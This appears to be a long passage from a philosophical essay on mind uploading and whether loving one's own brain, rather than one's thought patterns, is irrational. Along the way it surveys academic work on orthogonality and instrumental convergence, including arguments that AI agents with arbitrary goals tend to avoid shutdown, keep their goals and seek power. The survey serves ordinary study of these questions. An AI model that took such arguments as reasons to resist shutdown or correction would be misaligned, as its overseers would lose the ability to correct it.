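But suppose Ben wants his thoughts to continue so that he can complete his bus ticket collection. His reason for preserving his thoughts is only as good as his reason for collecting tickets, and the commenter thought every terminal value irrational. The commenter called this "deferred irrationality" and could not explain why it was better than the immediate kind, which Ana shows when she values her brain for its own sake.

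There doesn't seem to be an explanation, because serving an irrational end indirectly is no better than serving it directly. Ben's one advantage is that his thoughts are a more flexible means. If he gets bored with bus tickets, he can use his thoughts for something else, just as a traveller with cash can change her plans more easily than one with a non-refundable ticket.

### What a very intelligent being could want

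Some people would defend Ana by pointing out that even a far more intelligent being could love its own brain. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claims that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and means–end reasoning. His main reason is that an agent can use this skill to pursue any goal. For example, an artificial agent could plan brilliantly and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

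One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is worth wanting and then want it. This objection fails if Hume was right that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone, but Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. The agent might have other desires strong enough to override the motivation its beliefs produced. It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs in question. Or engineers might build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires.

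This leaves open whether Ana is irrational, because Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible. He writes about intelligence rather than rationality because some philosophers use "rational" to mean something more demanding. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Bostrom takes no position on whether this man is irrational and says only that he need not be unintelligent. He even allows that there may be moral facts that every *fully* rational agent would grasp, since an agent could plan superbly and still miss them. One brilliant surgeon might love her own brain above everything else and another might enjoy frightening children, but the fact that such people are possible doesn't justify either attitude.

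The thesis is a reply to anyone who assumes that Ana would stop loving her brain if she were cleverer. But an end isn't beyond criticism just because an intelligent being could have it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes a similar mistake, in which people defend a claim about what is theoretically possible and then rely on a stronger one when they discuss the dangers of AI.

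Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, doubt that the thesis is true of every kind of intelligence. They accept it for what they call instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. But people who warn about superintelligent machines usually have in mind general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. Human beings can ask whether their goals are worth having. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on this goal and give it up, and they see no reason why a far more intelligent agent couldn't do the same. If they are right, a wiser Ana might reflect on her love for her brain and give it up.

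Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that an agent needs some standard for deciding whether one goal is better than another. Imagine a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which is considering whether to switch to preserving ecosystems. It still has its original goal, so it judges the options by how many paperclips they will lead to, and keeping that goal nearly always leads to more. In an exception Häggström describes, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine adopts the new goal, and offers 10¹⁷ paperclips as a reward for doing so. The first machine then changes its goal because that will lead to more paperclips.

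The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its real goal had always been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This comes close to making his claim true by definition. By the same reasoning, a monk who loses his faith after thirty years was never simply devoted to God, and nobody ever changes their mind about an ultimate end. Häggström also leaves open whether there are objective moral facts. If there are, an agent might judge its goals by a standard independent of them.

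His reply is more convincing for a machine with a single goal than for a person with many. Müller and Cannon point out that people often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another. Ana can question her love for her brain because it conflicts with her wish to see her daughter grow up, but she can also question that wish because it would mean losing her brain, so being able to reflect on her goals doesn't determine which of them she should keep.

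### Whether almost any goal gives a reason to survive

The first premise of the usefulness argument resembles another of Bostrom's claims, the instrumental convergence thesis. He thinks certain means serve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, improving one's mind, and acquiring better technology and more resources. An agent can usually do more to achieve a future goal if it still exists. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of fetching coffee, which you can't do if you're dead.

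Several philosophers have objected that something can be useful without being rational to pursue. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he would rather spend the time on other things. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Similarly, Ana might achieve most of her goals more easily as an upload, but she would have to give up her brain to become one. Whether uploading is worth that loss depends on how much she values her brain, so its usefulness can't show that she values her brain too much.

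It is also unclear what counts as serving a goal. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that claims about instrumental convergence depend on an account of what it is to promote a goal. On the simplest account, something promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but we then have to specify the alternative we are comparing it with. Uploading makes Ana more likely to see her daughter's wedding than dying this year would, but perhaps no more likely than a successful operation would.

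Gallow tests the thesis with a mathematical model. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. For each complete way the world might turn out, a number represents how well that outcome would satisfy her. We treat these numbers as random, subject to three conditions:

- We expect every outcome to satisfy her equally well on average.
- An outcome is as likely to exceed that average by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount.
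- Learning how well one outcome would satisfy her tells us nothing about the others.

Sia then chooses the option that maximises her expected utility. In the decisions Gallow thinks most realistic, she can care about any difference between her options, including what she did to reach an outcome.

He proves that if Sia has only two options, and makes a single choice between them, she is just as likely to prefer either one. This applies to a choice between living and dying as much as to any other. With three or more options, some can be more likely choices than others. If all the numbers come from the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ, our uncertainty about the expected utility of an act A has a standard deviation of

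σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²)

where P_A(W) is the probability of outcome W if she does A. An act with one certain outcome gives σ, while an act that leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability gives about 0.71σ. Averaging over several outcomes makes an extreme expected utility less likely, so a more certain act has a better chance of being the best option, and also a better chance of being the worst. Sia is therefore somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.

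Gallow finds two further tendencies when the agent makes a series of choices. First, she is more likely to keep her options open. Suppose she sees ten prizes, one a day, and must take one, which ends the game. The first prize has only a one in ten chance of being the one she wants most, so she will probably wait. Second, she is likely to preserve her own desires, at least in simple cases. Suppose she can choose between *a* and *b* now, or first change her desires in a way that will make her choose *a*. The three possible results are *a* with her old desires, *b* with her old desires, and *a* with her new ones. If the values she assigns to these results come from the same distribution, each result is equally likely to be the one she likes best, so she will keep her desires two times out of three.

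But he finds no general tendency to stay alive. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Only one of her possible plans takes the safe option immediately, and all the others start with a round of Russian roulette. If she has no tendency to favour one plan over another, she will probably play.

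If the commenter's first premise is about every possible set of goals, Gallow's model gives us reason to doubt it. The premise is much more plausible for the goals people actually have, because most of us want things that take time and that we have to be there for. But the second premise is less plausible for actual people, since they also want to swim in cold lakes, nurse their babies and grow old in the bodies their husbands fell in love with. Some of them might be satisfied with a perfect simulation of the lake, but others want to be physically in the water.

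### Survival as a kind of power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the idea of instrumental convergence. His agent also maximises expected utility, and it moves through a series of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of final outcomes. The agent is certain that its utilities won't change. All we know about these utilities is that the agent doesn't value all outcomes equally, that every range of utilities is possible, and that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally probable assignment.

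Tarsney understands power as the range of lotteries over final outcomes that an agent can bring about. He defines four ways in which one situation can give an agent more power than another. Two of them let us relabel the outcomes before comparing the situations, so that what matters is how much the agent can control, regardless of which outcomes.

| X gives more power than Y if … | Agent with random goals |
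|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y does, and others too | is more likely to choose X |
| X also lets the agent shift some probability between outcomes in any direction, starting from any lottery in Y | almost certainly chooses X |
| X offers every lottery that Y does, and others too, after relabelling | is at least as likely to choose X as Y |
| X also allows shifts in every direction, after relabelling | is more likely to choose X |

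On this account, survival increases an agent's power. A dead agent can't affect anything, so death leaves only one lottery. If the agent lives, it can get that same lottery by doing nothing, or get others by acting. An agent with random goals is therefore more likely to choose to live.

Tarsney and Gallow disagree about survival largely because Gallow lets Sia care about the difference between being dead and being alive but idle. Tarsney admits that his argument idealises slightly by assuming that doing nothing leads to the same lottery as dying. If the outcome included the agent's own death, the agent couldn't get that outcome by doing nothing. His result fits an agent that cares only about the rest of the world, but Ana also cares what happens to her, including to her brain.

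Suppose we apply his model to Ana anyway, and assume that the operation and the upload are both certain to work, the clinic will stay open, and a short delay makes no difference. She can still upload whenever she likes after the operation, but she can't get her brain back after uploading. The operation therefore gives her more power, and somebody who knew nothing about her values should think her more likely to choose it. This is the usual advantage of postponing something irreversible, and it might disappear if the operation were dangerous or the upload gave her abilities she needed soon. But if usefulness means having more options, it doesn't always favour thought patterns over bodies.

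Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of an agent whose goals we don't know. Imagine ten possible outcomes and two kinds of power. The first lets an agent rule out any one outcome and make the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster would choose the first and rule out the disaster. An agent that wants only one outcome would choose the second, which gives that outcome a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/9. Which power is more useful therefore depends on what the agent wants.

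Thorstad raises a related problem about counting in his discussion of a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. The theorem shows that in certain simple environments, most ways of distributing rewards among an agent's possible states favour keeping more states within reach. Shutdown is a single state that leads nowhere else, so most of these agents avoid it. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent only counts sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. We could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another, but then we would no longer be judging what agents will do by counting states.

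The commenter's claim that thoughts serve "almost any" set of values faces the same problem. We can list a thousand goals that need a living body by naming a different lake to swim in each time, and as many that need only thought by naming a thousand theorems to prove. The length of either list doesn't matter much to Ana, who needs to know how much she cares about swimming and about mathematics.

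### Whose thoughts have to continue

Even when it is useful for someone's thoughts to continue, they don't always have to be one's own. Ana wants her daughter to be safe and loved. If Ana's sister would look after the girl just as well, and would want the same things for her, this goal gives Ana no further reason to survive. A scientist who wants someone to find a cure for malaria should be glad to leave the work to a better scientist. Only some goals depend on a particular person, such as Ana's wish to watch her daughter grow up, which her sister can't fulfil for her.

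Bostrom makes a similar point about software. A program that can copy itself or move between machines has little reason to preserve itself as a particular physical object. It has more reason to preserve its goals, because any successor with those goals will work towards them. He considers this reason more fundamental than the reason to survive, and says the opposite may seem true of humans because survival is usually one of our final goals.

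If that is right, usefulness gives people more reason to keep their goals and skills than their thought patterns. Ben's patterns include his shyness, his memories of a dull childhood and his habit of losing his keys. He could achieve most of his goals more efficiently if a clinic replaced these patterns with those of a confident, organised person who wanted the same things. He would probably refuse, because he wants to go on being Ben. But this wish is no more useful for his other goals than Ana's wish to keep her neurons is for hers.

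Bostrom's reason for preserving goals also applies to any goal. As long as Ana loves her brain, she is likely to protect it, so she has an instrumental reason to go on loving it. A man devoted to paperclips has the same kind of reason to stay devoted to them. Bostrom describes cases in which it makes sense to change a final goal, for example to become someone whose promises others can trust. He also mentions people who don't particularly care for children but decide to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake.

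Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires anyone to preserve their goals. Suppose Ana stops loving her brain on Friday. On Thursday she had the goal of keeping it and was doing everything that goal required. On Friday she doesn't have the goal, so she can't be failing to take the means to it. She never neglected a goal while she had it. This timing argument seems right when the change is instantaneous, but it is less convincing when she causes the change in advance. Suppose that on Monday she takes a pill that will remove her love on Friday, knowing that she will then destroy her brain. From Monday to Friday she still intends to keep her brain, but she has already done something that she believes will prevent it.

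Ana can rationally go on loving her brain whichever side is right. If rationality requires people to preserve their goals, it requires her to keep this love, and if it doesn't, she may keep it or let it go.

### Useful means and worthwhile ends

Even if we grant the first two premises, the third is doubtful. Ana's thoughts may serve nearly all of her goals, and her brain, once something else can produce those thoughts, may serve only the goal of keeping it. But money also serves nearly every goal, and a miser who loves money for its own sake and won't spend it hasn't chosen a better end than someone who loves listening to the cello. Many things people most sensibly value for their own sake, such as an evening with an old friend, are not especially useful.

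A means stops being useful when we have nothing left to do with it. Suppose Ben has finished his life's work, said goodbye to everyone and achieved all his other goals. If he still wants to go on thinking, the earlier usefulness of his thoughts doesn't explain why he should. He now values them for their own sake, as Ana values her brain.

The commenter's comparison was unfair because it treated thoughts as a means and the brain as an end. As means, both are equally useful today, because nobody can yet run a person's thoughts on anything except her brain. If Ana needs to think in order to raise her daughter, she needs her neurons too. The commenter was objecting to extra value beyond the brain's usefulness for thinking. But if we consider thoughts and brains as ends, usefulness is no reason to prefer one to the other. The complaint that love of the substrate makes sense only as a terminal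 value applies to everything people value purely for its own sake.

When a ferry is the only way across a river, everyone who works, shops or has family on the other side needs it. If the council then builds a bridge, most people never think about the ferry again. But one woman may miss it because she loved standing on the deck in the early morning. Her neighbours can say that she no longer needs a ferry, and she will agree, but that doesn't show she was wrong to love it.

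### Support from one's other values

The third premise might be more plausible if it were about support instead of usefulness. It would then say that a person's terminal value is better justified the more her other values support it. Michael Smith has defended a similar view about coherence among desires. This version also fits how people reconsider their terminal values. Bostrom notes that human goals can be inconsistent, and that some people might want to change a few of their final goals to reduce the inconsistency. They could do this without relying on any standard outside their own values.

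Ana loves conversation, is proud of her work as a teacher, and wants to understand her daughter. Her friends could then argue that a wish for her thoughts to continue fits with all of this, but her attachment to her neurons fits with nothing else in her life. They would conclude that she should trust that attachment less, and let it go when it conflicts with the rest of her values.

This is a better argument than the commenter's, but it depends on what "support" means. If one value supports another by helping to satisfy it, the argument is again about usefulness. If support means only that the values don't conflict, Ana's love for her brain caused very little conflict in the forty years before she fell ill. And when two of her values did conflict, she could end the conflict by giving up either one.

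More plausibly, values support one another when they express a common concern, so that it would be strange to have some without the others. A man who loves his garden, feeds the birds and hates to see healthy trees cut down evidently cares about living things. If he also wants to remain a living thing, that wish is less puzzling than it would be by itself. The same could be true of Ana if, for example, she danced for years, gave birth at home, likes having her grandmother's hands and has asked for a burial without a coffin. Many of her other values would then support her love of her living brain, and her friends would have misjudged her.

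Another patient might have neglected his body since he was a student, thought of it as a nuisance, and often said that he would be glad to live without one. Then a clinic offers to upload him, and he discovers that he can't bear to lose his neurons. His friends could fairly ask what has changed. He may have mistaken a fear of not surviving for a love of neurons. When a value is unconnected to a person's other values, we have a reason to look for this kind of confusion. If his friends look carefully and find none, it is harder to see what he has done wrong. People sometimes fall in love with something that has no connection with the rest of their lives. An accountant who has never cared about nature may become fascinated by moths, and nobody thinks she needs other values to support that interest.

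A person's values can also support one another and still be terrible. Someone who has devoted his life to a family feud may admire the relatives who killed for it, despise the ones who made peace, and bring up his sons to continue it. Each of these attitudes supports the others. If he began to feel sorry for a boy on the other side, none of his other values would support that pity, so on this view he should give it up.

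So the repaired argument can give a particular person some reason to doubt a particular value. It can't show that everyone who values their body for its own sake has such a reason, because that depends on what else they value. It could also count against Ben. If he has always laughed at people who want to be remembered, forgets most of what he reads and is happy to let his opinions change, he may have some reason to doubt his wish to preserve his exact patterns of thought.

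## The body as a means when survival is uncertain

Suppose Ben cares nothing for his neurons and wants only to go on thinking. If he doubts that uploading would work, he has a practical reason to keep his brain, because it is the only thing he knows can keep him thinking. How strong that reason is depends on how likely uploading is to work and on what he stands to gain or lose.

### Searle's Wager

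In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar presents the choice about uploading as a bet on who is right, the inventor Ray Kurzweil or the philosopher John Searle. Kurzweil expects computers to think, and expects people who upload to live much longer and become far more intelligent. Searle denied that running a program could ever amount to thinking. He imagined himself locked in a room with an English rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to hand out in reply to the ones he receives. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. Searle thought that computers likewise manipulate symbols that mean nothing to them. If so, an upload of Ben could talk exactly like him without thinking at all.

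Agar calls his argument Searle's Wager. If Ben has to destroy his brain in order to upload, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Kurzweil is right | Searle is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ben refuses | He lives, with whatever enhancements a biological brain allows | He lives, with the same enhancements, and has escaped death |
| Ben uploads | He lives longer, free of disease and with a much greater intellect | He dies, and an unconscious machine replaces him |

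Agar models his argument on Blaise Pascal's argument that it is prudent to believe in God. Pascal thought that belief might bring an infinite reward, so even a tiny chance of God's existence was worth betting on. Nothing in Agar's table is infinite, so he needs probabilities. He imagines someone who is 80 per cent confident that Kurzweil is right and 20 per cent confident that Searle is, and claims that this much doubt, or even less, makes uploading irrational.

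We can't check that claim without utilities, which Agar doesn't supply. Let refusing be worth 1 to Ben, death 0 and a successful upload *u*. The expected utilities are:

- Refusing: 1
- Uploading: (0.8 × *u*) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.8*u*

Uploading is the better choice only if *u* is greater than 1/0.8, or 1.25. That is, Ben must value a successful upload enough to accept a one in five chance of death for it. If a successful upload would be worth 1.2, he should keep his brain, even though he has no attachment to it and thinks uploading would probably work. If it would be worth 2, he should upload.

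If Ben is ill and has only a few bad months left, refusing might be worth 0.05 on the same scale. He should then upload if 0.8*u* is greater than 0.05, or *u* is greater than 0.0625. An upload a tenth as good as a healthy life would be enough, which is consistent with Agar's exception for the terminally ill.

If Ana comes to share Ben's doubts, the value she places on uploading falls from 0.4 to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. She then has two reasons to keep her brain, only one of which depends on loving it.

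### How much doubt is enough

Agar sometimes writes as if any doubt about surviving an upload were enough reason to refuse it. He says that where there is room for rational disagreement, we shouldn't treat the probability of Searle's being right as zero, and adds, "This is all that the Wager requires." Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, replies that too many of our actions might kill us for a rule against such actions to guide anyone. John Danaher's posts summarising the debate, republished by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, give crossing the road as an example. Another is having a brain implant, which Agar thinks could be sensible. The arithmetic supports Levy, because if Ben's doubt were only one per cent, a successful upload would need to be only about one per cent better than refusing to justify the risk.

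According to Danaher's *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar conceded in his reply, *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012), that the size of the risk matters. But he argued that it is large enough, because intelligent people who know the same arguments disagree about whether machines can think, and each side should take seriously the possibility that it is wrong. He imagined an omniscient being who offers us a bet on our main philosophical beliefs, in which we win a little money if they are true and die if they are false. Agar is fairly sure that physicalism is true, but he wouldn't bet his life on it.

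Danaher objects that this bet merely restates the wager. The bet is also easy to refuse because the prize is small. Someone who wouldn't risk her life on physicalism for $100 might risk it for another five hundred years, and she would think harder about it if she were dying.

### Whether the gain would be modest

Agar therefore has to show that a healthy person would gain little by uploading. He expects the people who face the choice to be healthy. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey hopes that medicine will reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which new treatments add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy each year. Agar thinks this is likely to happen before uploading becomes possible, because uploading requires a complete understanding of the brain and of how to turn its workings into computation. People who expected to live for a thousand years would have much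 more to lose by dying, and wouldn't need a computer to keep them alive.

Agar also thinks people would want the extra intelligence less than Kurzweil supposes. Most of us would prefer a one in ten chance of $1 million to a one in a thousand chance of $100 million, although the average winnings are the same, because the first million buys so much of what we want. A modestly enhanced brain would likewise let people learn languages with ease and play better bridge, and few of our present desires require more than that. Radical enhancement might even frustrate some of them. It might make parents stop caring about their children's welfare, and Agar suspects that this prospect would horrify them.

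In an earlier post quoted in the LessWrong thread, Danaher took the lottery example to show that Agar was relying on risk aversion rather than maximising expected utility. But Agar doesn't need a different rule. If someone wants $100 million only ten times as much as $1 million, the first ticket already has ten times the expected utility of the second. Danaher also asked whether Agar was predicting how people will choose or telling them how they should, which is a harder question for Agar. If Ben would love to think a million times faster, the fact that most people wouldn't care gives him no reason to refuse.

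Levy objects, as IEET reports it, that how attractive a prize seems depends on where one starts. Someone with ordinary savings may prefer a certain £1 million to a one per cent chance of £150 million, but a multimillionaire may not. People who already had long lives and enhanced brains would be like the multimillionaire. Levy accuses Agar of judging the risks of uploading from these people's position and the benefits from ours. Agar had considered a similar objection, in which Donald Trump was the person who would think little of a million dollars. He answered that we can't adopt a superintelligent being's outlook before we become superintelligent. That may be true of us, but the people in Levy's objection would already be partway to superintelligence.

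In his 2012 reply, Agar added that joining a vast intellect might erode people's individuality. Danaher answers that uploading needn't increase anyone's intelligence that much, though he admits that this makes it less clear what uploading offers that a long biological life doesn't. He also doubts that it matters which technology is *likely* to arrive first. Patients can choose only among the treatments that exist at the time, and if uploading comes first, longevity medicine won't yet be available to them, whatever was forecast.

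Ben also has to consider that an uploaded life could go badly. Some people in the LessWrong thread feared that a criminal could steal a digital mind and torture copies of it for longer than any human life. Others replied that the same computer could run as many happy years instead. Both possibilities count toward *u*, which averages over all the ways an uploaded life might go. If Ben fears the bad outcomes more than he wants the good ones, he has a reason to keep his brain even if he is certain to survive uploading.

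The writer who started the thread expected that technicians would either leave the original brain intact or wait until the patient had died. In either case, Ben would not be risking his life on the upload. The wager is strongest against a healthy person who is considering a destructive scan, and perhaps few people will ever be in that position.

### Whether an upload would be conscious

Since Searle published his argument in 1980, doubts about conscious machines have come to draw more on biology. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth questioned computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. In a digital computation, only the order of the steps matters, but what a brain does may also depend on exact timing, continuous electromagnetic fields and chemicals that diffuse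 freely. Some biological functions also need particular materials. For example, a computer can simulate a stomach but can't digest food.

Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He leaves open the possibility of a conscious artefact, but thinks it may have to be closer to a biological system than an ordinary digital computer is. If he is right, Ben should worry about a digital upload no matter how accurate the simulation is.

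The philosopher Ned Block raises a related doubt in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025). A neuron and a chip might do the same job in different ways, just as a pendulum clock and a quartz clock can keep the same time. The dispute is over whether consciousness depends on the job or on what performs it. Sean Carroll, who interviewed Block on the podcast Mindscape, says Block has long argued that consciousness involves more than inputs and outputs.

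Some links between consciousness and biology shouldn't trouble Ben. Even if consciousness evolved because it helped animals survive, that wouldn't prevent a computer from having it. According to Saad's *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, the crucial claim is the "biological requirement", which is roughly that, at least in our world, nothing has experiences unless it has biological states. That requirement still wouldn't give Ben a reason to keep his own neurons, since lab-grown neurons should meet it just as well.

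On the other side, Chalmers points out that nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness either, so our ignorance about silicon is no special reason for doubt. He then considers a gradual replacement in which the engineers' parts respond to every input exactly as the old ones did, so the patient's behaviour never changes. If her consciousness disappeared suddenly, replacing one tiny component would have ended it. If it faded, at some stage she would see only in black and white but still sincerely praise the colours of the sunset. Chalmers finds both hard to believe, and concludes that she would stay fully conscious throughout.

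As Chalmers acknowledges, this assumes that a computer can reproduce everything neurons do. If the timing and chemistry that Seth describes make that impossible, the engineers could never build the replacement parts. Someone who thinks the material itself matters can grant that engineers could build the parts and still hold that consciousness would fade. Agar takes that possibility seriously. He compares the process to Alzheimer's disease in a patient whose electronic assistant supplies the names she has forgotten, except that Ben might not know the assistant was there. People can be wrong about their own experience, and some patients with brain damage insist that they can see when they are blind. But those patients walk into furniture, which the woman in Chalmers's story would never do.

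Experiments may not settle the matter. Agar imagines surgeons replacing the part of Ben's brain that does arithmetic with an implant, and then asking him whether multiplication feels any different. Ben might well say no even if the implant did no real thinking, because it would pass the same answers to the rest of his brain. It is no more use to ask people who have already uploaded. If a faithful upload would claim to be conscious whether or not it was, the rule for updating credences gives

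(0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.8

and Ben is exactly as unsure as he was before. Chalmers predicts that most people will stop doubting once they have friends with partly artificial brains. They may, but unless an unconscious upload would behave differently, they won't have learned anything that favours one side.

Expert opinion gives Ben little guidance. *AI and Consciousness*, a 2026 book draft, cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, of whom 25 per cent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 per cent by 2100. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, an online commentary, notes that only about a third of philosophers in a 2020 survey accepted functionalism. Even fewer may accept computational functionalism, which is a stronger claim. But a person can reject functionalism as a general theory of the mind and still think that uploads would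 be conscious. Chalmers, for example, thinks that consciousness is something beyond the physical facts, and he expects a good enough upload to have it.

A credence of 0.8 is defensible, then, but so are much lower ones. Ben can work out how good a successful upload would have to be at each:

| Credence that uploading would work | If refusing is worth 1 | If refusing is worth 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.051 |
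| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.25 |

A healthy person's choice about uploading may depend on whether Seth or Chalmers is right. A dying person who cares only about continuing to think should probably upload even if she agrees with Seth, unless she thinks the chance of success is tiny.

### Conscious, but somebody else

Agar's table combines the question of whether the upload is conscious with the question of whether it is Ben. In the column where Kurzweil is right, the upload is conscious and is Ben, and in the other column it isn't conscious. Agar has left out the possibility that the upload is conscious but is somebody else.

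Chalmers separates the question of whether an upload would be conscious from the question of whether it would be the same person as the original. If Ben had a molecule-for-molecule identical twin, the twin would have the same kinds of experience as Ben, but if someone killed Ben and spared the twin, Ben would still be dead. So even a proof that uploads are conscious wouldn't show that Ben would survive being uploaded.

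If Ben is 80 per cent confident that the upload would be conscious and 70 per cent confident that a conscious upload would be him, his credence that he would survive is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. When he is healthy, a successful upload now has to be worth about 1.79 instead of 1.25.

There is also a 24 per cent chance that he will die and a conscious person with his memories will take his place. He might prefer this to leaving nobody behind, since his replacement would finish his work and look after his friends. If he gives this outcome a utility of 0.2, a successful upload needs a utility of only 1.7.

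Doubts about identity and doubts about consciousness call for different precautions. Gradual replacement may reassure Ben if he is afraid that a sudden copy would be someone else. But if consciousness requires living cells, gradual replacement with silicon would still destroy his consciousness, only more slowly. A duplicate brain made of living neurons would remove most of the doubt about consciousness, but Ben could still wonder whether the person who woke up was him.

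### Being uncertain and being undecided

One commenter in the LessWrong thread thought it made no sense to assign probabilities to these possibilities. On this view, functionalism and its rivals are different choices of language, and the choice determines which statements can be true or false. We can find one language more useful than another, but we can't be 70 per cent confident that it is the correct one. So we can't calculate Ben's expected utility by averaging over the theories.

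This is hard to accept about consciousness. Either Ben will feel something after the scan or he won't, and how he uses the word "conscious" can't affect which. Seth explicitly treats this as a fact that linguistic consensus doesn't determine. Some philosophers doubt there is a clear fact here. Daniel Dennett, for example, concluded that the usual notion of conscious experience is incoherent. Agar replies that Dennett's arguments may make some people more confident about uploading, but shouldn't convince them that it carries no risk.

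Someone in the thread also complains that if one side may postulate an undetectable risk of annihilation, so may the other, for example that we will all be annihilated unless we upload, or that a newborn mind has a half-life of three hours. But undetectable risks aren't necessarily equally likely. People have given reasons for thinking that consciousness depends on living tissue, while the three-hour half-life is made up and has nothing to support it.

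The commenter's view is more plausible about identity. When a ship's planks have all been replaced, two people who know its whole history can disagree about whether it is the same ship without disagreeing about anything that happened to it. Suppose Ben knows that the scan will destroy his brain, and that a conscious upload will wake with memories that came from it. Perhaps "Will it be me?" is then like the question about the ship. Chalmers thinks there is a further fact about whether Ben survives. If he is wrong, Ben has no fact left to be uncertain about, but he still has to decide how much he cares about the upload's future. Calling the upload "me" won't decide that for him or make uploading any safer.

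An oracle that answered factual questions could help Ben if he were uncertain, but not if he were undecided. Suppose he is healthy, is 80 per cent confident that he would survive uploading, and assigns a utility of 1.2 to a successful upload, 1 to refusing and 0 to not surviving. Uploading has an expected utility of 0.96, so he refuses. If the oracle could first tell him whether he would survive, he would upload if the answer was yes and refuse if it was no, for an expected utility of (0.8 × 1.2) + (0.2 × 1) = 1.16. The answer is worth up to 0.16 to him, which is a reason to wait for better neuroscience if he can.

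But if he already knows all the facts and hasn't decided how much to care about the upload, the oracle can't tell him anything new, so there is no 20 per cent chance that he will turn out to have died. A range of utilities describes his state of mind better than a probability does.

Ben may not know which of these problems he has. He might be 70 per cent confident that there is no deeper fact about survival, and think that if there is one, uploading is as likely to kill him as not. His credence that uploading would kill him, whatever people called it, is then 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The commenter would probably say that Ben is still confusing languages with facts, but some of the risk remains unless Ben is certain that the commenter is right.

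Ana's hesitation could have similar causes. If she doesn't know whether the upload would be conscious, she can study the arguments of Seth and Chalmers. Those arguments can't help her if she hasn't decided how much she loves her brain, and she might do better to imagine life without it. She might also suspect that a brain isn't worth loving for its own sake. In that case, she is uncertain if there are facts about what is worth loving, and merely undecided if there aren't.

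## The case that some terminal values are irrational in themselves

Ana's suspicion that a brain isn't worth loving for its own sake makes sense only if some ends are worth having and others aren't. Hume and his followers think we can't use reason to tell which are which, but people often feel they can recognise an irrational end, even if the person who has it knows all the facts and pursues it efficiently.

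### Ends that seem crazy

*Hume on Rational Final Ends* (Piper, 1988) gives three examples of final ends that might seem irrational in themselves. John Rawls imagined a man who wants nothing more than to count blades of grass. The billionaire Howard Hughes spent his last years drugged in a dark, sealed room, watching old films, avoiding all human contact and accumulating land and money. Someone else might want to howl at the moon every evening.

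Piper argues against the view that a person acts rationally if she achieves her final ends efficiently, whatever they are. On this view, Hughes was rational as long as he got his drugs and his films without wasting effort. Most people would hesitate to agree, and the view can't explain their hesitation because it has no standard for judging final ends. Some scholars have tried to find such a standard elsewhere in Hume's work, for example in his account of the calm passions. Piper argues that it isn't there and that Hume meant what he said.

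A Humean could explain part of the hesitation. We suspect that Hughes was ill and that the way he lived frustrated many of his other desires. The man who counts grass is harder to explain this way if he wants nothing else. But calling him crazy doesn't tell us what is wrong with him, and until we know that, we can't tell whether Ana has the same fault.

Richard Norman thought such desires are irrational because they are unintelligible. Borrowing an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, he said that we can't understand someone who simply wants a saucer of mud until she tells us what is desirable about it, perhaps that she enjoys the smell. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, replies that Norman has confused understanding why a person wants something with understanding why it makes sense for her to get it. We may have no idea why she wants the mud, but if she does want it, we can see why she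 would pick it up. And if a desire is intelligible only when there is a further reason for it, then no ultimate desire is intelligible, including the desire to avoid pain.

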